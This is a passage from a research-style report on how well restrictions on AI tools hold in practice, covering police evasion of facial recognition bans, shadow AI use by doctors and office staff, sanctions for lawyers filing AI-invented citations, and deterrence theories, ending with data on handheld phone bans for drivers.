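San Francisco banned facial recognition in 2019, but its police then asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which returned a match. The department admitted that these requests broke the city's rule but faced no consequences from the city. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) reports that the non-profit Secure Justice sued two months after MacMillan's article, alleging that the police had broken the ban many times.

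Some borrowing happens without a request. The director of a regional intelligence centre in Northern California told MacMillan that its analysts always pass on a lead when they get a hit. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said that police circulated photographs of suspects to other forces, which could run searches on them without being asked. The police department called his claim a conspiracy theory.

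New York's police department, like a hospital, approves some databases and not others. Legal Aid Society (2025), the city's main provider of public defence lawyers, describes a case in which the department's own systems failed to identify a suspect from a protest. A fire marshal then ran the photograph through Clearview AI, which police policy did not approve, and passed the results to detectives. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reports that the ruling quotes friendly emails between the marshal and the detective. The judge dismissed the case, concluding that the fire department had acted as law enforcement and that the prosecution should therefore have disclosed the fire department's records.

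The dismissal was a far more serious consequence for the prosecution than any San Francisco imposed on its police. But it resulted from the failure to disclose the search, not directly from the use of an unapproved tool. Such cases rarely come to light, because police seldom mention facial recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it.

These cases show that some officers evaded the bans, but the documented numbers are small. If Austin's police would otherwise have run one search a week, the 13 documented searches in 20 months would be about 15% of the expected total. The weekly rate is only a guess and 13 is a minimum, so the true share could be much higher. Still, having to email a colleague in another town probably discourages many routine searches that officers would run if they had the software themselves. The bans may have cut use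 substantially while failing in the cases where officers most wanted an answer.

Police have also argued that some bans still allow them to use facial recognition. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans. More recently, Blake's *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (2026) reports that Milwaukee police no longer use the technology, though cases involving past use remain in the courts.

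*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to give local police the facial recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. A city ban would still apply to the city's own officers, but borrowing could soon become easier because more of the neighbouring forces they work with would have the software.

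Hospital staff can borrow access in the same way. If a clinic's rule covers its own employees and computers, a doctor there can ask a friend at another hospital to use that hospital's chatbot for them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but few doctors would need to ask, since they can use a chatbot on their own phones.

### When the employer supplies a good tool

Vendors and consultants often advise employers to provide a good approved tool so that staff have no reason to use their own. There is little data on whether this reduces the use of personal tools, and the data that exists is mixed.

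The most useful figures come from a 2025 survey of 2,108 British GPs by the Nuffield Trust, a health policy institute, and the Royal College of General Practitioners. The resulting report, *How are GPs using AI?*, found that 13% used AI tools provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. Optum, which sells software to GP practices, helped to fund the report.

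Among the 17% of GPs who used a practice tool, about a quarter also used one of their own (4 out of 17), compared with about 13% of the other GPs (11 out of 83). By this rough comparison, GPs who used a practice tool were nearly twice as likely to use their own as GPs who did not. If supplying a tool simply replaced private ones, one would expect them to be less likely to do so.

The comparison is biased against the practices, though. GPs who like AI are more likely both to take up the practice's tool and to find another, and the survey can't separate that enthusiasm from the effect of supplying a tool. The picture is more favourable among GPs who use AI, since about three quarters of those with a practice tool used nothing else.

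The two kinds of tool may also do different jobs. Of the GPs who used AI, over half used it for notes and documentation, and 28% used it to support clinical decisions. A scribe doesn't help a doctor with a puzzling rash, so some doctors whose practice buys one will go on asking a chatbot.

Some American figures are more encouraging, and suggest that high AI use can exist alongside little unauthorised use. In one survey, 81% of doctors said they use AI professionally, while in another only 15% of providers admitted to having used an unauthorised tool. Together, these figures would mean that perhaps four fifths of the doctors who use AI do so without knowingly breaking the rules. But the surveys asked different questions, and a doctor whose hospital has no policy may not think of any tool as unauthorised.

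Workplace data from other sectors also don't show that people switched to approved tools. In Denmark, more people used chatbots where employers supplied one, but the result doesn't show which chatbot they used. In Verizon's data, the share of users on private accounts fell slightly, which fits a slow move to company accounts. But regular AI use tripled in the same year, so the number of people on private accounts could still have grown a lot.

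Hospitals are now supplying AI tools on a larger scale. Boston Children's Hospital has built an internal chatbot and, according to 24x7, is beginning to adopt a health product from OpenAI while keeping the chatbot running. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the Midlands region of the NHS chose Heidi as its only supplier of note-taking AI in July 2026. Other regions have not yet done the same, so the NHS could learn a lot by counting the AI scribes other than Heidi that clinicians use in the Midlands, now and in a year, and making the same counts in a region where each trust still chooses its own.

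## Lawyers, courts and the duty to check the result

Hospitals with approved-tool lists try to control which AI products doctors use. Most lawyers may instead choose their own tools, but they are responsible for every document they sign. This kind of rule suits litigation because some mistakes are easy to prove. Anyone can look up a published judgment cited in a court filing, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to.

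### What lawyers answer for

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association said that lawyers may use generative AI but must protect their clients' confidences and check what the tool produces. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion as also saying that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on which uses the firm permits.

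Federal judges can enforce the duty to check under a rule that long predates chatbots. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explained to the Senate that anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that it rests on existing law or a non-frivolous argument. A judge can sanction a signer whose filing does not meet that standard, whatever tool they used.

In England the main authority is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a joint judgment on a housing claim and a claim against a Qatari bank. Lawyers in both cases had put false material before the court, and the judges knew or suspected that AI had produced it. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. This includes research that someone else did with AI, just as lawyers are responsible for a trainee's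 work. The judges also endorsed guidance against entering non-public information into public chatbots.

English regulators and the Bar Council had already published three warnings about chatbots between October 2023 and January 2024. The judges therefore said that the people who run firms and chambers must now take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone complies. The judges also said that a public rebuke alone would rarely be enough. But contempt of court requires knowing that the material is false, or not honestly believing it to be true, so a lawyer who only failed to check has not committed it. According to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings.

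### Declarations and approved tools

According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, some banning AI-generated filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose AI use. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for all its cases but decided against it.

A declaration of AI use could help a judge decide which filings to check first. But a lawyer who doesn't bother to check citations may not make the declaration either, and scientific authors declared only a tiny fraction of their AI use when journals asked. Lawyers may also disagree about what to declare, now that research services such as Westlaw and Lexis have AI built in.

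Newer rules instead ask lawyers to vouch for their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a state court rule requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." Texas has proposed a similar rule, and the State Bar of California wants to add a duty to verify to its rule on honesty towards courts. These rules govern the result and require an explicit signature. They add little to lawyers' existing legal duty, though a lawyer who has to sign such a statement may be more likely to check.

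Courts are stricter about tools when they regulate their own staff. In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court adopted an AI policy for its district judges and their staff. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that the policy bars ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and allows only tools that the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved. Judges may not use AI to reach a finding or judgment. Staff must log each use and how they verified the output, according to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025).

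Kerala has combined an approved-tool list, a ban and internal logs of AI use. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) adds that judges remain fully responsible for the content of their orders. The list is meant partly to protect confidentiality, which checking the order can't do. The logs could help an inspector, but only if staff record their use of forbidden chatbots on their phones.

### How many lawyers use AI

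The best recent figures on American lawyers come from the legal software company 8am, which surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. LawNext reports that 69% use general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, but it also counts specialised legal tools in the 69%, so a change in definition may explain some of the increase.

Only 46% said their firm had adopted general-purpose tools. The gap between 69% and 46% may overstate shadow AI, because 45% of respondents practise alone and need nobody's approval. Some of them probably use ChatGPT without thinking of it as something the firm has "implemented".

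Only 9% reported a written policy that the firm actively enforces. Another 10% had an informal policy or one enforced inconsistently, 24% were working on one, and 43% had no policy and no plans for one. These numbers are less alarming than they look, because a written policy would do little for a lawyer working alone. The duty to check applies with or without a policy. But larger firms without one seem to fall short of what the Bar Association asks of managers.

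A good AI policy doesn't guarantee accurate citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that didn't exist. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. When told of the problem, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the filing said about the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and didn't penalize the firm.

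### Counting invented citations

US courts don't systematically track AI-related sanctions nationally. Most counts rely on one researcher's public database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. By its own description, it covers decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on material AI made up. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions, and can't include false citations that nobody noticed.

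The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. The worldwide total includes more cases involving people who represent themselves than cases involving lawyers. Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October and counted the American decisions that involved a lawyer.

| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
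|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Of these 587 decisions, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment of more than a dollar. Many of the rest record only a warning. The median payment was $3,000, counting fines and payments of the other side's legal costs.

The well-known cases show what makes a penalty heavier. Vaquill AI's account covers all of them except the New York case, and the details of *Mata* come from Charlotin's account.

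| Case | What the lawyers did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Stood by fake cases and submitted copies of them that ChatGPT had also invented | $5,000, plus letters to the judges whose names they had used |
| *People v. Crabill*, 2023 | Noticed the problem, told nobody and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they supported | $110,204 |
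| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | Was not forthcoming when the court asked | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| New York federal case | Filed false citations, then gave the lawyers who exposed them the "runaround" over payment | Loss of the case and nearly $39,000 |

The New York award, reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, went to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. Courts depend on opposing lawyers to do much of the checking, and awards like this pay them for it.

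### Whether the rising count means the rule is failing

The false citations in the database show that the duty to check has failed in some cases. Judging how much the duty helps would require the rate of false citations among AI-assisted filings, both with the duty and without it. Nobody knows either rate, because nobody counts AI-assisted filings and every American lawyer is under the duty.

Growth in use explains part of the rise. In the 8am surveys, the share of legal professionals using AI roughly doubled in a year. If decisions keep arriving at this year's pace, the 2026 count will be slightly more than double the 2025 count, which is about what growth in use would produce. The jump from 14 to 207 is much too large for growth in use to explain, unless lawyers who already used AI also began to rely on it far more heavily.

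Better reporting probably accounts for some of that jump. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts this because better searching should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair objection to the idea that Charlotin became better at finding decisions. But it doesn't rule out that judges and opponents became better at noticing fakes, because a fake that everyone missed in 2023 left no decision to find.

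Many decisions also reach the database late. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, and ten months later it held 939 from before 2026. The last two weeks of December can't account for all of the extra 249. The 2026 figure will presumably grow in the same way.

These decisions are a very small share of litigation. *The New Pro Se* (2026) analyses about 2.8 million federal civil filings over 18 years, or roughly 155,000 a year. Even if all 361 lawyer decisions from 2026 came from federal civil cases, they would be about 3 for every 1,000 cases begun over the same months. The true share is lower because some of the decisions come from state courts.

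Invented citations would be much more common if lawyers usually filed their tools' output without checking it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The study's questions may have been harder than everyday ones, and the tools have changed since. Still, with most of the profession using AI, either most lawyers check the results or most false citations go unnoticed. For cases that don't exist, checking seems the more likely explanation, since an opponent can discover the error in a minute.

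People without lawyers offer a rough comparison, since they are also responsible for what they sign but have no licence to lose. They account for 885 of the American entries, against 587 for lawyers, although they made up only about 17% of plaintiffs in recent federal civil cases. Adjusted for those shares, they appear about seven times as often as lawyers.

We can't safely credit much of that gap to professional discipline. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Their opponents usually have lawyers, who will check the citations. Some of the entries also come from state courts, where many more people represent themselves, so the ratio of seven is probably too high.

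Penalties haven't stopped the behaviour. The same paper cites a federal court in Indiana that found earlier, lighter sanctions had not deterred it, and argues that sanctions come too late and are applied unevenly. The duty to check seems to keep invented citations to a small share of filings, but the number of lawyers who ignore it grows as more lawyers use AI.

### Real cases, wrong claims

Invented cases are the easiest errors to find, because looking up the case name shows that they don't exist. In 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support, and a checker has to read the judgment to catch that.

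Demir tested how often language models make this mistake. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion that cited another case, and asked what that case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar ruling from a different case and added the option "none of these". Six chatbot-style models picked a wrong ruling on 38% to 86% of these questions. Most were small, cheap models, so the strongest ones may do better.

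Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best chatbot's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations, at little extra cost. If courts or opponents ran such checks on every filing, a result rule would catch many more wrong citations. But the most cautious decision model rejected 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, so lawyers would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

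An approved-tool list would help less than expected. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the American lawyer entries named a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers.

### When judges use AI

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after the parties pointed out errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors including misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who had no part in the case. Julien Neals of New Jersey had forbidden AI in his chambers, but he wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or disclosure. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had no rule on AI, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and one of his clerks had used the AI search tool Perplexity.

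Neals's chambers had a ban on staff use of AI and Wingate's had no rule, yet both ended in the same embarrassment. These two cases can't show that bans are useless, because chambers where a ban held would never make the news. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Wingate's order was an early draft that had skipped the usual review by several lawyers. He now requires a second independent review, with a printout of every cited case attached to the draft. Those printouts should come from a proper database, since the lawyers in *Mata* also produced copies of their nonexistent cases. Neals put his ban in writing and added several levels of review.

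*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges. Only 112 replied, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least occasionally, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They used legal AI products more than general chatbots.

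About a third of the judges permitted AI in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories don't always match what judges allow. One judge who "formally prohibits" AI lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, while another, who permits and encourages AI, bars it from writing any order, opinion or communication. Two others complained of having few or no approved tools.

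One judge without an official policy said staff and lawyers could use AI, search Google or ring a cousin, so long as the arguments had merit and the cases were real: "I care about the result being correct."

### What nobody has reason to report

That approach works when someone can see the error and gains by reporting it, but much legal work has no such person. In the 8am survey, 58% of those using general-purpose AI used it to draft correspondence, 54% to brainstorm and 47% to summarise documents. If a summary leaves out an important clause, no opponent will check it, and the client may find out years later or never.

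Leaked confidences are even harder to catch. Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's lowest acceptable settlement into a personal chatbot account and gets back an excellent letter with no errors. Neither the client nor the other side knows what the lawyer typed. Checking the letter won't reveal the leak, so courts and firms that worry about confidentiality have to regulate the tool. One judge in Jaitley's survey allows staff to summarise documents only inside Westlaw or Lexis, to keep court papers from reaching the public. That rule is as hard to enforce as a hospital's list of approved tools.

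Weaker judgement can be just as hard to see. A lawyer who adopts a chatbot's theory of the case may cite ten real judgments accurately but miss the argument that would have won. A judge whose clerk relied on an AI summary may write an opinion that seems sound but overlooks a fact on page 400 of the record. The losing party might notice the omission and appeal, but would have no way of knowing that AI was involved. Several of the judges surveyed said they didn't know whether the people in their own chambers used AI.

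## Why people use tools they have been told not to use

Most people under these rules could break them without anyone finding out. Even so, Danish employers' bans probably cut chatbot use by a third to two thirds, while ICML's ban on its reviewers cut detectable AI use by only about a fifth. A good explanation of rule-breaking should account for both results.

The table lists six explanations. More than one can be true in the same office, but they call for different remedies. For example, training will not change what a doctor does if she already knows the rule and thinks it is wrong, and stricter monitoring is a poor way to inform a clerk who has never heard of the rule.

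| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The expected penalty is too small | People obey where they gain little or expect someone to catch them | Make detection more likely |
| Obeying takes too much effort | People obey when the permitted way of working is quick | Make the permitted way easier |
| People don't know the rule | Use falls once someone tells them | Publish a short, clear rule |
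| Managers tolerate it | Use follows the manager's attitude more than the written policy | Hold managers responsible |
| People think the rule is wrong for their case | Experts and senior staff break it knowingly | Allow exceptions and give reasons |
| Colleagues and rivals do it | Early bans hold and late ones fail | Act early and apply the rule to everyone |

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker published the classic version of this explanation, a theory of crime, in 1968. Applied to AI tools, it says that a person obeys when

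chance of detection × penalty + personal cost of breaking a rule > benefit of the tool

Suppose an accountant's employer bans chatbots. In the Danish surveys, Humlum and Vestergaard found that users saved an average of 25 minutes on each day they used one. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $25 a day, or $2,500 over 100 days of use in a year. If the penalty were $20,000, about two months' pay, the accountant would be better off obeying only if the chance of being caught were above 12.5% a year. If breaking a rule also bothers the accountant as much as losing $500 would, the threshold falls to 10%.

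The example overstates what most employees gain. The typical Danish user turned to a chatbot every third or fourth working day, or about 65 days a year, which lowers the break-even chance of losing $20,000 from 12.5% to about 8%. The employer also gets most of the saved time. About 80% of users spent it on other work, fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure, and only 3–7% of the productivity gains reached workers' pay. The accountant's share of the $2,500 would be $75 to $175, less than the $200 expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $20,000.

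Employees also care about finishing on time and impressing the boss, so they benefit from using a chatbot by more than the pay alone. But if that benefit is fairly small, a mild dislike of breaking rules could keep many people away from chatbots even when nobody checks, which may be why the Danish bans worked reasonably well. ICML reviewers, who are unpaid, and students keep every hour that a chatbot saves them. Differences in how researchers measured use must also account for some of the gap between Denmark and ICML.

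In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but research on crime suggests that this isn't so in practice. Nagin reviews this research in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people much more than the severity of punishment. In one study he cites, young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes on turning 18, although adult courts punish much more harshly. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an essay Nagin published in 2013, adds that even draconian punishment deters little when people think they are unlikely to be caught.

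Nagin's explanation is that getting caught brings informal penalties, such as disapproval from friends and family and lost standing, which don't depend much on the sentence. Suppose an accountant who is caught would pay a $5,000 fine and lose $15,000 worth of reputation. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost is $1,000. Doubling the fine raises it to $1,250, but doubling the chance of detection raises it to $2,000.

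Being likely to get caught deters people only if the penalty is unpleasant enough. Nagin describes a randomised trial in which the threat of a short, nearly certain spell in jail made people pay overdue fines. If the worst an accountant faces for using a banned AI tool is an email from the IT department, the rule may not stop them, even if they are sure to be caught.

NSI (2024), a review of research on how people perceive the risk of punishment, also ranks likelihood as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because some people would rather get a punishment over with. The NSI review says that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules. Much of the research concerns street crime, and office workers may respond differently, though many have more reputation to lose.

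When an employer increases detection, employees may hide their AI use more as well as obey the rules more. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it. They described being "very alert" not to leave AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. Better detection can also find more violations than anyone can handle. At one of the Australian infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, data-leak detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

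### The effort of obeying

Security researchers noticed long before ChatGPT that employees stop following rules that slow them down. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that each person will put up with a limited amount of effort and inconvenience for the sake of the organisation's security, and complies less after reaching that limit.

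Another explanation is that people have limited patience for rules. Unlike an explanation based on expected penalties, it implies that whether people obey one rule depends on the others they have to follow. A nurse who has already logged in to four systems, changed a password and filled in a privacy form may have no patience left for a rule about chatbots. If so, the hospital could improve compliance with its AI policy by removing the form.

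Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. Forty-seven employees described times when following the security rules slowed their work, and 37 wrote down passwords because they had too many to remember. Thirteen described people borrowing colleagues' logins because new accounts took too long to set up. One newcomer got access after about four months, shortly before leaving. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also identifies conflict between security and productive work as the main problem.

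Hospitals that take months to approve a tool also create conditions for unapproved use. Swedish doctors described turning to ChatGPT for help that their approved systems didn't provide. In a Cybernews survey of office workers, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

Effort also explains why people avoid tools that their employer wants them to use. In a survey of 2,050 staff at firms with at least 1,000 employees, WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) found that 45% had used unapproved AI in the past 30 days. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the same period and done the work by hand. People who simply wanted to use as much AI as possible would not have bypassed those tools.

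The compliance budget is hard to test because nobody can see how much of it a person has left. Whenever a nurse breaks a rule, one can say the budget had run out. A proper test would remove some other burden from half the wards, chosen at random, and check whether those wards followed the AI policy better. It is easier to test whether a good approved tool replaces the forbidden ones. Leaders at several of the Australian operators said staff kept using public chatbots after Microsoft Copilot arrived, particularly where they thought Copilot lacked features.

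### Not knowing the rule

According to a release from WalkMe, 34% of workers in its survey didn't know which AI tools their employer approved, and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policies. In an earlier survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work, published by WalkMe's owner, SAP (2025), 51% had received conflicting guidance.

These figures show that many employers explain their rules badly, but ignorance can't account for all the unapproved use. Even if all of the 34% had used an unapproved tool, at least 11% of workers must have known the list and used a tool that wasn't on it. The real number is probably much higher, because about a third of the workers WalkMe surveyed don't use AI at all, and many of those who didn't know the list may have had no reason to look at it. The survey also can't fully separate the two groups, because workers who don't know which tools are approved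 can't reliably say whether they have used an unapproved one.

People who know the rules best also break them. TechIntelPro reports a survey by the security company UpGuard in which 69% of chief information security officers said they used unapproved AI. Staff with more security training reported using it more. One possible reason is that training teaches people to recognise which of their tools lack approval, so they report more of them. Some security chiefs may also be testing the tools as part of their job. ICML's reviewers are a clearer example, since some of those who had asked for the ban broke it.

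Telling people the rule may improve their knowledge more than it changes their behavior. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people using ChatGPT at work, found that employees generally knew little about what happens to the data they enter, though company policies helped somewhat. If anything, employees under restrictions used ChatGPT for slightly more purposes, and the type of policy made no other significant difference. Like the Melbourne study's comparison of bans, this study leaves out anyone who stopped because of a policy. The researchers recommend mandatory training with practical exercises.

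Ignorance is a more plausible cause in medicine, because few British GPs have had formal AI training. A clear one-page rule takes so little effort to write that a hospital should try it first, even if it changes the behaviour of only a few people.

Companies that study why people use prohibited tools tend to identify a cause that their own products address. WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other software, blames poor guidance. Neon Cyber sells browser security, and *New Research Finds Workforce AI Policy Compliance is an Enforcement Problem* (2026) attributes noncompliance to enforcement rather than awareness, based on a survey of just over 200 American workers.

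### Managers who know and tolerate it

In a Cybernews survey, 57% of the people who used unapproved AI tools said their manager knew and was supportive. They make up about 34% of everyone surveyed. Nanji's *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees* gives the 57% without saying that it covers only users, so a reader could easily take it as a share of everyone surveyed, which would mean that nearly every user had a supportive manager.

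If a worker's manager approves of a banned tool, the expected penalty for using it is close to zero whatever the policy, because a penalty depends on being caught by someone who objects. Many managers are also poorly placed to object because they use unapproved tools themselves. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that 73% of managers surveyed did so, compared with 62% of professionals.

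Managers have a reason to ignore rule-breaking because employers judge them largely on their team's output. Kirlappos and colleagues found line managers complicit in security workarounds because they, like their staff, put productivity first. Many employees had learned the rules from their manager or colleagues rather than from the security department, yet none of the three managers interviewed had received any security training. In the study of blind and low-vision professionals, one participant with some supervisory duties had "turned a blind eye" several times and expected to continue, as long as people used AI responsibly and their work improved.

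Senior leaders also send mixed signals. In WalkMe's survey, 78% of executives said they needed to discipline employees for using unapproved AI, while 62% thought the risks of unapproved AI were overstated compared with the risk of using AI too little. So at least 40% held both views. Staff at some Australian operators took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, and one organisation planned to block public chatbots only once it had a company version to offer. NHS doctors heard both warnings about AI scribes and encouragement to adopt them.

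The Danish surveys support this explanation, because chatbot use was far more common where employers encouraged it than where they said nothing. But the evidence that managers tolerate forbidden tools comes mainly from employees who use them, and they have an obvious reason to believe, or to tell a pollster, that their managers approve.

If managers are the weak point, another email to all staff will achieve little. An employer would do better to hold managers responsible for what their teams use. The English High Court took a similar approach when it told the heads of law firms and chambers to make sure everyone complied.

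### Thinking the rule is wrong for this case

Professionals spend years learning when general rules don't fit, so many of them feel entitled to make an exception. Criminologists use the term "neutralisation" for the excuses that let people break a rule without feeling like rule-breakers. Typical excuses are that nobody will suffer, the work had to get done, or the rule is unreasonable. Siponen and Vance applied the idea to computer security in 2010 and found that employees who accepted such excuses were more likely to say they would break their employer's security policy, though the study didn't measure whether they actually did.

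The blind and low-vision professionals had a better argument than most for using banned tools. One described how hard it is to find a colleague's message in a meeting chat by pressing a series of keys while everyone waits. An employer that bans AI to protect its data may not have considered this person. Some had to choose between using AI secretly and giving up productivity they felt they needed to keep their jobs.

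People who break a rule for reasons like these often take precautions of their own. An employee in the Kirlappos interviews copied files with an unencrypted memory stick, against policy, and then deleted them from the stick. The Swedish doctor who typed a patient's history into ChatGPT left out the name. Both may have misjudged the risk, because software can often recover deleted files and a rare set of symptoms can identify a patient in a small town.

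Kirlappos and colleagues call this "shadow security" and argue that organisations should learn from it, because it shows which rules don't fit the work. All 118 of their interviewees understood that the information they handled was sensitive, but they may have been unusually conscientious, since they volunteered through a company newsletter.

This explanation fits the high rates among security chiefs better than effort or ignorance does. It also fits ICML, where many reviewers went beyond even the permissive policy. Penalties might not help much, because people who think they are right don't expect others to condemn them. An exceptions procedure is more promising. Some of the Australian operators have one that lets staff use an unapproved tool if someone formally accepts the risk. It has to be quick, though, or people will ignore it as they ignore the rule.

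There is little research on AI specifically. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment on how employees justify breaking AI rules when resources are short and whether they feel proud and guilty at once, but it does not yet report results.

### Colleagues and rivals

An employee who obeys a ban on chatbots can fall behind colleagues who don't. Suppose the risk and discomfort of breaking the ban are equivalent to losing $1,000 a year, and a chatbot is worth only $200 a year to the employee if nobody else in the office uses one. Suppose also that abstaining costs the employee another $150 a year for each tenth of the office that uses one, because the abstainer looks slow. The employee will then obey as long as fewer than about half of the others use chatbots, and will start using one when more of them do.

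Two offices with the same rule and similar staff could therefore have very different levels of use, depending on how many people were already using chatbots when the ban began. This would explain why early blocking seems to have worked at the one Australian operator that reported no unapproved use. At another operator, people were already using ChatGPT when the policy began, and "the inertia of that has continued". The NeurIPS ban on AI-written position papers also came late and didn't stop the practice from spreading.

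Competition should be the strongest motive where people are ranked directly against each other, as when students are graded on a curve or researchers compete for places at a conference. Reviewers gain little by outdoing other reviewers, so the high rate of AI use in ICML's reviews suggests that saving time was enough of a motive on its own.

Fear of falling behind also depends on which AI tools colleagues have. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 full-time employees for *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage* and found that poor company AI made them more frustrated but less afraid of missing out. A likely reason is that when the whole office has a bad tool, nobody is getting ahead with it. If so, an employer that licenses a good chatbot for one department could increase unapproved use in others.

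Colleagues can also make people more likely to follow a rule. In the Kirlappos interviews, 20 employees said that co-workers' actions led them to behave more securely. One had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked. That works because everyone in the room can see an unlocked screen, but they usually can't see a chatbot on someone's phone.

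## Earlier restrictions on technologies and how well they held

An unenforceable rule can still change what people do. Employers and regulators rarely see anyone use a chatbot, but employers' bans in Denmark probably changed behavior anyway. A rule is unenforceable when the authorities can't catch enough violators to make people fear punishment much, and ineffective when people behave as they would have without it, which means a remaining share close to 1.

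A rule can also be easy to enforce and have little or no effect. For cars built after February 1975, the US government required a warning light that came on for four to eight seconds when the driver turned the key, plus a chime if the driver's belt was unfastened. An inspector can check compliance by starting one car of each model. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport found that 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore their lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one.

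Most studies of AI rules cover no more than a year or two. Researchers followed some older restrictions for much longer, so we know more about whether early compliance with them lasted.

### Phones at the wheel

In 2001 New York became the first American state to ban all drivers from talking on hand-held phones. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that 2.3% of drivers were on the phone before the law, 1.1% in the first few months after it, and 2.1% by March 2003. On those figures, the ban had almost stopped working within about a year.

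But mobile phones were spreading quickly, so 2.3% was a poor guide to what New Yorkers would have done without a ban. *Long-term effects of handheld cell phone laws* (McCartt, Hellinga and colleagues, 2010) compared three places that had bans with places that did not. Roadside observers counted drivers talking on handheld phones, and the researchers estimated how many would have done so without the law.

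| Place | Fall in use straight after the ban | Time of last count | Use compared with no ban | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 41% | Nearly 5 years later | 43% lower | 0.57 |
| Connecticut | 76% | 3.5 years later | 65% lower | 0.35 |
| New York | 47% | 7 years later | 24% lower | 0.76 |

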